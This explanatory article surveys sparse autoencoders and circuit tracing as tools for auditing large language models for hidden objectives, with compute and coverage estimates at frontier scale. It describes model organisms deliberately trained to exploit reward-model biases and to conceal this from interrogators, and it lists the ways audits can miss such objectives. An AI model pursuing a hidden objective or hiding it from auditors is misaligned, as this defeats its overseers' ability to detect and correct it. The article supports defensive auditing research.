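# Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing for finding hidden objectives in frontier-scale models

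## Hidden objectives, feature dictionaries and why model size matters

Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are two methods for reading the internal activity of a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A sparse autoencoder breaks that activity into a long list of components, many of which people can name. Circuit tracing follows how the components combine to produce a given answer. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces, and that in almost all cases they do not understand those mechanisms. As a result, nobody can look up a model's goals in a specification.

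In an alignment audit, researchers try to find out what hidden goals a model has. They have tried both sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing in audits of models they had deliberately given a secret goal. It is harder to establish whether these methods keep working as models grow, partly because the companies with the strongest models seldom publish how large those models are.

### Why good behaviour does not settle the objective

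An objective here is a goal that a model acts on consistently, including in situations unlike those in its training. It is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) uses the term in this sense. For that paper, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models and to keep quiet about doing so. A reward model is a network that scores answers during training in place of human raters.

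Both halves of the definition can be tested. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the exercise on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, for instance that answers score higher if they end with a film recommendation. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases, but held five back. The finished model exploited the held-back ones too, which separately learned habits would not explain. A version they trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way. The model did not hide its odd behaviour at first, and explained it quite freely when questioned. After further training not to confess, it almost never confessed to an automated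 interrogator.

An auditor can't rely only on watching what a model does, because different objectives can produce the same behavior. Suppose a financial adviser recommends the same cheap fund for ten years. She may want her clients to do well, or she may want the commission, which happens to be highest on this fund. Her clients can't tell which from her advice until a worse fund offers a higher commission. Asking her doesn't help much, since she would give the same answer either way.

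The technical name for this is non-identifiability: many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, set it out in a form that makes the difficulty easy to locate. They describe each output $o$ by a list of numbers $\phi(o)$ and suppose that the model's reward is a weighted sum of them, $R_\theta(o) = \theta^\top \phi(o)$, with the weights $\theta$ unknown. The probability that the model prefers output $o^+$ to output $o^-$ is then

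$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top(\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is a constant. The evidence bears on $\theta$ only through the differences $\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)$. Add to $\theta$ any vector at right angles to all the differences observed so far, and every probability stays exactly as it was. In the adviser's case, client benefit and commission always rose and fell together, so no record of her past advice can divide the weight between them. Bou and colleagues show that further rounds of evidence can narrow the range of candidate objectives. But the narrowing needs cases in which the candidates disagree, and an auditor who has no idea what the hidden objective is may not know where to find one. Hence the interest in looking inside.

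### Implanting an objective so that a search can be scored

When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, researchers can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the audit missed it. To get round this, they train a known flaw into a model and see whether a method finds it. The result is called a model organism, a term from biology. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for empirical proxies that let people study future risks under controlled conditions. An objective that researchers put into a model on purpose is an implanted objective. In an auditing game, one team implants the objective and another team, which isn't told what it is, tries to work it out. Taylor and colleagues also gave their investigators models with no such flaw. Without these, a method that flagged every model would get a perfect score.

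Human investigators can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes using AI agents instead, starting many of them from the same point and comparing how often they succeed with and without a given tool.

Implanted objectives may not resemble the ones that arise by accident, as the Anthropic researchers acknowledge. There is evidence that how an objective is implanted matters a good deal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms with 14 different hidden behaviours. They implanted some by synthetic document fine-tuning (training on generated documents that describe the behaviour) and others by transcript distillation (training on conversations that demonstrate it). The models trained on documents were easier to audit. The success rate in an auditing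 game therefore depends partly on how the target model was trained.

### From layers to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of $D$ numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is called an activation. Later layers receive information from earlier layers only through the residual stream.

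Individual neurons, the units inside each layer, are mostly a poor guide to what a model represents because they tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, and that it represents more concepts than the space has dimensions or the network has neurons. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $D$. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the concepts interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference is tolerable as long as few of them are active at once.

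If that is right, the job is to recover the directions, and a sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do it. It rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction of length one, and $f_i(x)$ is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that direction is present. The constant $b$ is a bias, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the other terms do not reproduce. The set of directions is the dictionary, and its size $F$ is the dictionary width. A feature is a direction together with its activity $f_i(x)$. To compute $f_i(x)$, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. Training sets all the weights and directions without a human-supplied list of concepts.

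Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, with a loss that for directions of length one comes to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\Big].$$

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding $x$, and the second penalises total feature activity, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the second part, a wide dictionary could rebuild $x$ in countless ways, with thousands of features on at once and no reason for any of them to mean anything. The first part is needed because switching every feature off would minimise the second. Together, they favour rebuilding $x$ from a small number of active features. In the widest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Each $v_i$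 has a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink every $f_i$ and stretch every $v_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty without making the features any sparser.

A feature is at first only a number in a list, with no label. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most (the top 20, in this case) and read them. If nearly all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature gets that label. Templeton and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly a thousand activations of a feature matched its proposed label. Strong activations matched well, but weak ones matched less closely, and the bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

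This procedure checks whether the concept is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues found it much harder to measure whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. For an auditor, an inactive "deception" feature is therefore only weak evidence that the model is being honest. An active one isn't strong evidence of deception either. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies differs from being able to lie, and that both differ from lying.

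### The chain an audit depends on

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do and testing the descriptions. An audit that uses this process to find a hidden objective depends on five conditions. The model must represent the objective, the dictionary must have a feature for it, the feature must rank high enough for someone to inspect it, the investigator must recognise what it means, and a causal test must confirm it. If each condition held 80% of the time, given the ones before it, the audit would succeed about 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). A failed audit looks much the same from the outside whichever condition wasn't met. Claims about how model size affects each condition currently rest more on argument than on measurement.

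An objective may not correspond to any single direction. A model could in principle exploit fifty reward-model biases through fifty unrelated habits. In the Llama replication, though, Sheshadri and colleagues found a single feature that was active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, when it added needless decimal places and when it urged users to vote. It was also active on the training documents that described the biases. Larger models are probably more likely to have such a shared feature if they generalise better because they reuse shared mechanisms, but they may also have more capacity to represent each habit separately.

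Model size most clearly hurts coverage, the share of a model's concepts that a dictionary captures. A larger model presumably has more concepts, so a dictionary of fixed width covers a smaller share of them. Its residual-stream vector is also longer, so each feature takes more compute to learn. Because the loss is an average over the training text, learning a feature for a rare concept reduces it very little. A dictionary trained on one layer can also miss what the model represents only at another. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the middle of the model, where they expected abstract features. More compute can offset some of these problems.

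**Ranking.** An auditor can't read millions of features, so the results depend heavily on how the features are ranked. The sparse-autoencoder tool in AuditBench ran 50 generic prompts, kept the 50 most active features at each token and discarded the rest. Ranking is much easier with a good set of prompts to compare. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports audits of a Mistral and a Qwen model with three implanted objectives, one of them the promotion of a fictional dessert brand. Sorting features by how much more active they were on prompts that brought out the objective than on control prompts put the right feature first in all six runs. But an auditor starting from nothing doesn't have prompts that bring out the objective. Ranking should also be harder in larger models, where more features could outrank the right one, unless the comparison isolates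 the objective well.

Investigators can have the right evidence and still fail to recognise what it means. In the Llama replication, the bias-exploiting feature responded mostly to chemistry terms and other technical writing on ordinary text, with some machine learning mixed in. An investigator who labelled it from those passages would probably have moved on, and Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure it would have helped an auditing team. AuditBench found a similar problem with AI investigators. Tools that surfaced accurate evidence when tested alone often failed to improve the investigation, because the agents used them too little, couldn't separate the useful evidence from the noise, or never turned the evidence into a hypothesis. More capable models make better investigators and may have cleaner abstract features, but they may also rely on concepts for which people have no word.

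To confirm that a feature contributes to a suspected behaviour, the investigator changes the feature's activity while the model runs (called steering) and checks whether the behaviour changes too. An attribution graph, which maps how active features contribute to one output, can suggest which features to change. This test takes little compute compared with training the dictionary. Larger models might carry the same information along several routes. Changing one feature would then have less effect, and a correct hypothesis could look wrong.

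### What "frontier-scale" can mean

The natural measure of size is the number of parameters, but for most of the strongest models that number is not public. Templeton and colleagues withheld it for Claude 3 Sonnet, citing safety and competition. "Frontier-scale" therefore has to mean roughly the size of the strongest models of the day. In practice, people judge whether a model is at the frontier by what it can do. On a capability index that the research group Epoch AI maintains, the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Capability is an imperfect stand-in for size, since better training can make a model stronger without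 making it bigger.

Parameter counts are at least public for open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the largest of these models when it came out in October 2026, according to *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新* (刘, 2026). *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Amazon followed in December with an open model of 1.1 trillion parameters (Caixin, *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比*, 2026).

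Kimi K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, the target model in both AuditBench and the replication, but uses only about one and a half times as many on each token. Llama uses all its parameters on every token, whereas Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Adding sub-networks raises the total parameter count without lengthening the residual-stream vectors that a sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct, so the total may overstate how much harder that reconstruction becomes. Storage still grows with the total. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, Kimi's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, and an outside auditor has to load them, or a compressed version of about 1.4 terabytes, before collecting any activations.

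## How large a dictionary must be and what it costs to train

The auditor must choose how many features the dictionary will have. With too few, a hidden objective may not get its own feature. But training compute grows faster than the number of features, because a larger dictionary has more parameters and also needs more training data. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic measured this trade-off on two of their production models.

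### Width, error and model size

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on OpenAI's GPT-4. They dropped the penalty on total feature activity and used a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ most active features on each token and sets the rest to zero. This let them hold $k$ fixed and change only the width $n$. They fitted a formula to the error of fully trained dictionaries, and for $k = 32$ it comes to roughly

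$$L(n) \approx 0.20 + 1.49\,n^{-0.163}.$$

Here $L$ is the squared reconstruction error, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. The formula gives an $L$ of 0.36 for a million features and 0.30 for 16.8 million. Halving the second term takes about 71 times as many features, and adding features doesn't reduce the first term. Gao and colleagues suspect that this remaining error comes from structure or noise in the activations that sparse features can't capture.

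"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also reports results for dictionaries trained on smaller models that shared GPT-4's architecture. At a fixed $k$, larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and widening the dictionary helped them less. This is direct evidence that reconstruction gets harder as models grow, but it comes from one model family and doesn't test how well the dictionaries help find objectives.

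The widest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million features and used 40 billion training tokens. About 7% of its features ended up dead, meaning they did not fire once in 10 million tokens. In tests without countermeasures, the share reached 90%. To reduce it, Gao and colleagues started each feature's encoder weights parallel to its direction in the dictionary and added a loss term that trains dead features to predict whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. The extra term increased compute by only about 10%.

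Anthropic had more trouble with dead features than OpenAI did. The three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which roughly 2%, 35% and 65% were dead. The widest had only about 12 million live features, fewer than the GPT-4 dictionary had at half the width. Both teams counted a feature as dead if it did not activate in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some "dead" features may only have been rare. A feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would not activate in about 90% of such samples.

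It is less clear how much text a wider dictionary needs. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for full training grew as about $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. They point out that this can't continue forever, because each feature would get fewer and fewer useful examples. Templeton and colleagues suggest that if learning a feature requires a fixed number of examples of its concept, tokens must grow in proportion to the number of features. Making a dictionary ten times wider would then take 100 times the compute, compared with about 45 times under the GPT-4 trend.

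### How common a concept has to be

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To learn what determines whether a concept gets a feature, they studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. For each concept, they checked whether the dictionary had a feature specifically for it and counted how often its name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data.

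Frequency turned out to matter a great deal, and the threshold was similar in all four groups. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept became more than 50% likely to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below one over the number of *live* features. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the results by that number, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. As a rule of thumb, a concept that makes up a fraction $p$ of tokens needs

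$$F_{\text{live}} \approx \frac{1}{p}.$$

By this rule, something mentioned once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live features.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 documents mentions a hidden objective once, and that documents average 1,000 tokens. The objective then comes up once in 10 million tokens, and a dictionary needs about 10 million live features to represent it. The widest Sonnet dictionary had just enough, so its odds of having a feature for the objective would be about even or slightly better. Getting 10 million live features would take a total width of about 29 million with Sonnet's share of dead features, or about 11 million with GPT-4's. A dictionary of 65,536 features would be about 150 times too small. If each of those documents mentioned the objective ten times, a million live features would be enough.

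If only 1 in 10 million documents mentions the objective, the rule requires 10 billion live features, about 300 times the total width of the largest Sonnet dictionary. The objective would come up four times in 40 billion tokens of training text.

These figures are only a rough guide. The rule comes from concepts that a single word can name, but no single word names an objective such as exploiting a reward model's biases. A model may also represent its objective while processing text that never mentions it, which would make the concept more common than a word count would indicate. And Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether what mattered was a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text or in the model's own, because the two were so similar.

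A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could express by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York state. That doesn't help an auditor much if the parts look innocent separately. An objective can also use a feature the dictionary learned from common text, as may have happened with the bias-exploiting feature in the Llama replication. The frequency rule therefore predicts whether a clearly labelled feature exists better than it predicts whether the objective leaves any trace.

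### The bill for a 70-billion-parameter model

Llama 3.3 70B is a good example to work through because researchers have used it in several audits. It has the same dimensions as Llama 3.1 70B, which *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists as having 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers. Each feature needs 8,192 encoder weights to detect it and another 8,192 numbers to specify its direction. Ignoring a few small terms, a dictionary of $n$ features has $2 \times 8{,}192 \times n$ parameters.

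A standard estimate of training compute is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The table applies this estimate to dictionaries trained on 40 billion tokens, the amount Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. The percentages are shares of Llama's training compute. Meta says it trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives $6 \times 70\text{ billion} \times 15\text{ trillion} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

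| Features | Parameters per dictionary | Operations for one layer | Operations for all 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.1 billion | $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ (0.004%) | $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ (0.3%) |
| 1,048,576 | 17 billion | $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ (0.07%) | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ (5%) |
| 16,777,216 | 275 billion | $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ (1%) | $5.3 \times 10^{24}$ (84%) |

The widest dictionary covers a single layer but has almost four times as many parameters as Llama. Training it would take about 46,000 hours on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 180 hours for the narrowest. The narrow dictionaries probably need much less training text than the table assumes. The widest probably needs more, since Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to fully train their 16-million-feature dictionary.

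A dictionary with a billion features, enough to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, would have about 16 trillion parameters. Training it on one layer would take roughly nine times the compute used to train Llama if the amount of training text needed keeps growing as $n^{0.65}$, or about 37 times if it grows in proportion to width. Such a long extrapolation is rough, but it agrees with Templeton and colleagues, who thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Sonnet. They also thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

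These figures assume dense training, which multiplies by every feature even though nearly all of them are zero on any given token. A training step involves six matrix multiplications of about the same size. One computes how strongly each feature responds, so it must include every feature. The other five rebuild the activation and work out how to adjust the weights, and they can skip the features that are zero. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, known as sparse kernels, that do this. These kernels cut compute by up to a factor of six, which would lower the 84% in the table to about 14% and the one-layer figure to under 0.2%.

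Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters. At 16 bits each, 275 billion parameters take up 550 gigabytes, not counting the extra numbers the training algorithm stores for each one. Gao and colleagues had to split their largest dictionary 512 ways.

### Collecting activations and naming features

Training a dictionary requires first running the model over the training text and recording its activations. For Llama, a pass over 40 billion tokens takes about $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. That is less than a tenth of the dense training compute for the widest one-layer dictionary but more than 20 times that for the narrowest, so for small dictionaries, running the model takes most of the compute. A single pass can supply activations for every layer.

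Stored at 16 bits per number, one token's activation at one layer takes 16 kilobytes, so activations for 40 billion tokens take about 655 terabytes per layer, or 52 petabytes for all 80 layers. An auditor could discard activations after use, but would then have to run the model again for each new dictionary. Shuffling the activations thoroughly before training, as Templeton and colleagues did, would also be harder.

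The interpretability company Goodfire has trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a model with a trillion parameters, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and used the autoencoder's features to steer the model's reasoning. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from one layer over 3 billion tokens, which came to about 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire modified software designed to serve models to many users and had it process finished text instead of generating new text, since a model can read many tokens in parallel but writes them one at a time. A machine with eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such machines finished in about six hours. Goodfire says a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week. For a single layer, a trillion parameters is no longer a serious obstacle. But 3 billion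 tokens is not much text for rare concepts, since one that comes up once in a billion tokens would appear about three times.

After training, the features need labels. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes them by reading 20 passages of 100 tokens for each of 16.8 million features, it processes about 34 billion tokens, which takes about 7% of the compute needed for dense training of the dictionary.

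Checking every feature's label by rating 1,000 of its activations, as Templeton and colleagues did for a few features, would take about 3.6 times as much compute as training the dictionary, assuming 100 tokens of context per activation. Gao and colleagues also found that testing whether a feature fires everywhere its label predicts takes an extremely large amount of compute, so they used a less demanding method that recognises only simple patterns of tokens. They describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an earlier automated test would give the overly broad label "stop" a high score. They expect such mistakes to get worse in wider dictionaries, whose features are more specific. An auditor who trains a wider dictionary should therefore expect more slightly wrong labels, unless they also do more checking.

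### The largest public dictionaries

Most auditors download a dictionary rather than train one, so they are limited to the widths and layers that someone else chose. Google's first large public collection, *Gemma Scope* (2024), contained more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. Google trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the whole collection took more than 20% of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). The largest model that *Gemma Scope* covered at every layer had 9 billion parameters.

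*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *Gemma Scope*, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and four layers of each model also have one with a million. According to Endigest's automated summary of Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement, producing the collection involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

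*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers all layers of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. Two of these are mixture-of-experts models, whose shorter activation vectors let the dictionaries use fewer parameters per feature. The 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model has activations of 2,048 numbers, compared with 5,120 for the 27-billion-parameter dense model. As a result, a dictionary of 128,000 features for one layer of the mixture-of-experts model needs about 540 million parameters, while one of only 80,000 features for the dense model needs about 840 million.

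For larger models, the public dictionaries cover a single layer. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) introduced one dictionary for each model. The 8B dictionary has 65,536 features, according to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), but Goodfire does not give the width of the 70B dictionary on its model card. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* then announced the first public dictionaries for a model as large as DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire describes these dictionaries in *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*. Because few independent researchers can run R1, the company also released databases of the passages that activate each feature most.

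| Model | Parameters | Layers covered | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | All | 16,000 and 256,000 features; up to 1 million at four layers |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | All 64 | 80,000 features |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion, 3 billion active | All 40 | 32,000 and 128,000 features |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | Layer 50 of 80 | One, with 121 features active on an average token |
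| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Layer 37 | Two, for general reasoning and for mathematics |

Other releases in 2026 have mostly been for smaller models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 GPUs to train dictionaries for Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but for the largest model they released dictionaries for only the first nine layers. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists dictionaries for Gemma 4 and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. In June 2026, Goodfire's public page covered six models but did not include the Kimi K2 dictionary.

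All the dictionaries in the table are much smaller than the 34-million-feature dictionary Anthropic trained in 2024. By the frequency rule, even the million-feature Gemma dictionaries should usually miss concepts that appear less than once in a million tokens. Coverage across layers also drops sharply for models above 35 billion parameters, which most resemble today's strongest models.

The Llama 3.3 70B dictionary has two further limitations. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* says the company trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, so a topic that comes up in 1 of 10,000 conversations would appear in only about 100. Goodfire also removed toxic features before release. It says it removed about 3.5% of features in total, including dead ones, and that most of the harmful ones related to graphic descriptions of criminal content. An auditor looking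 for an objective involving such content would have to ask Goodfire for the missing features.

### Ways to make dictionaries cheaper

Wider dictionaries aren't always better, so some of the compute used to train them is avoidable. Goodfire found that dictionaries narrower and sparser than usual were better for steering, though it expects them to be worse for classifying text. He et al. compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. With the same number of features active, the wider dictionary's reconstructions preserved the model's performance less consistently when substituted for the original outputs. They suspect the wider dictionary had split stable features into less reliable pieces.

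Starting from an existing dictionary also reduces the compute needed for training. For the chat versions of the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues took the dictionaries they had trained on the base versions and continued training them on chat conversations. Similarly, they built dictionaries that span several layers, which take much more compute to train, from finished single-layer ones. Reusing dictionaries could help auditors in particular, since a model organism is usually a lightly retrained copy of a model that already has a dictionary.

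The largest potential saving may come from applying the mixture-of-experts idea to the dictionary, which both the OpenAI and the Anthropic team recommended in 2024. A small router sends each activation to one group of features, so the encoder doesn't have to test the rest. With 16.8 million features in 64 equal groups, the one multiplication that sparse kernels leave dense would shrink by a factor of 64. However, different groups may learn the same features, which wastes width. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) proposes more diverse and specialised experts to reduce this duplication. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead reduces the number of parameters, which would ease the memory problem that routing doesn't address.

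Most of these savings are in computation, and none makes a rare concept more common in the training text. An objective that appears four times in 40 billion tokens is just as rare when the dictionary takes a sixth as much compute to train. An auditor can use the saved compute to process more text, but for an objective this rare, choosing text in which it is likely to appear would probably help more. To choose that text, the auditor needs some idea of what the objective is.

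## What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

An auditor reads a dictionary's features, but the model computes with the whole activation, including the reconstruction error $\varepsilon(x)$ that no feature accounts for. If a hidden objective is represented in that error, the auditor could read every feature label without finding it. Researchers usually report the error's size as a single percentage, which is a poor guide to whether anything important is missing.

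### Two scores that can disagree

The usual percentage is variance explained, which is 1 minus the fractional error $L$ in the GPT-4 formula. With $\bar{x}$ for the average activation,

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}.$$

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted gives a dictionary of 16.8 million features a score of about 70%, and its constant term caps the score at about 80%.

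In a stricter test, researchers replace one layer's activations with their reconstructions while the model runs and measure how much its prediction loss rises. This loss is an average over tokens, and it is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the token that actually comes next.

The two scores can disagree because variance explained weights errors equally in every direction, while the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. A small error in a direction that determines the next word can therefore hurt predictions more than a large error in a direction that later layers ignore. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries at three places in each layer of the Gemma 3 models. The dictionaries missed roughly similar shares of the variance at all three places, but swapping in the reconstruction consistently hurt predictions more in the residual stream than at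 the other two.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a more extreme case. In many models, a few entries of the activation vector become enormous at certain tokens, often the first in a text. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction. If a direction carries a share $w$ of the variance, the total unexplained fraction $U$ splits into

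$$U = w\,U_{\text{along}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{elsewhere}}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction's share of the total variance, $w$, is about 99.9%, and dictionaries reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries therefore explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance in all other directions. These were small dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens. Better ones would presumably miss less, but their total explained variance would still overstate how well they reconstruct the other directions. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the dictionaries damaged the model's predictions up to 44% less with the same number of active features.

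Published scores also depend on which tokens researchers count. The Qwen team discarded activations with extreme norms when it trained *Qwen-Scope*. When Delisle and Tan included them, the share of variance that the typical *Qwen-Scope* dictionary missed was about 99 times as large outside the dominant direction as it was overall. When they excluded those activations, the two shares were nearly equal.

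Variance explained is more useful for comparing dictionaries that differ only in width. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active features fixed, prediction loss fell smoothly as reconstruction improved.

### What replacement cost GPT-4

Researchers often also express the result of the replacement test as a percentage. The intact model's loss counts as 100%, and its loss with the layer's activations set to zero counts as 0%. The 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this scale. Gao and colleagues considered the scale too generous, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor dictionary scores well. They instead expressed the loss in terms of pretraining compute. With the reconstruction swapped in, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

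Both figures can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2, and zeroing the layer raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% then corresponds to a loss of 2.18. Extra compute lowers a large model's loss only slowly, so a difference of 0.18 can equal a tenfold difference in compute.

That measurement dates from 2024. More recent dictionaries for Qwen3-8B score slightly higher on percentage scales. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 98.9% for a dictionary of about 64,000 features trained on 500 million tokens, and 98.4% for one trained on a hundredth as much text. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports 99.1% to 99.3% for the same model. But Qwen3-8B is small by current standards, and these percentages don't measure how much training compute the remaining loss is worth. They are weak evidence that replacement now causes little loss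 of performance in the strongest models.

Dictionaries with nearly equal scores on reconstruction and replacement can still differ in how well their individual features work for classification. "Size Doesn't Matter" compares a standard dictionary with a variant that activates features according to the angle between the activation and the feature, ignoring the activation's length. The two were nearly equal on both scores, but a classifier limited to one feature averaged 0.667 with the standard dictionary and 0.808 with the variant across eight sets of tasks.

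### What the error consists of

If a dictionary's only flaw is that it lacks some features, its error should be roughly a linear function of the activation $x$. Each missing feature is a direction, and a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ gives a rough estimate of how active that feature is. The error is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how active its feature is.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and on Llama 3.1 8B. They found the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation,

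$$\varepsilon(x) = Bx + n(x),$$

where $n(x)$ is whatever the linear prediction misses. They fitted $B$ on 150,000 tokens and checked it on 97,000 others. It typically predicted about half of the error, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The size of the error was more predictable still, with a linear formula accounting for 70% to 95% of its variation in most cases. Wider dictionaries also mostly struggled with the same tokens as narrower ones.

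As the dictionaries got wider, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank, as expected if wider dictionaries pick up missing features. The nonlinear part barely changed in the middle layers when the number of active features stayed the same. At some other layers it fell somewhat with width, but there were few dictionaries to compare. This suggests that widening alone won't reduce the error below a certain floor. Such a floor is consistent with the constant term in the GPT-4 formula, which prompted the study, but Engels and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters.

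The makeup of the nonlinear part is less clear. Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part missed 59% of its variance, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part probably contains some unlearned features, though fewer than the linear part. A slower but more accurate way of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause of the nonlinear error.

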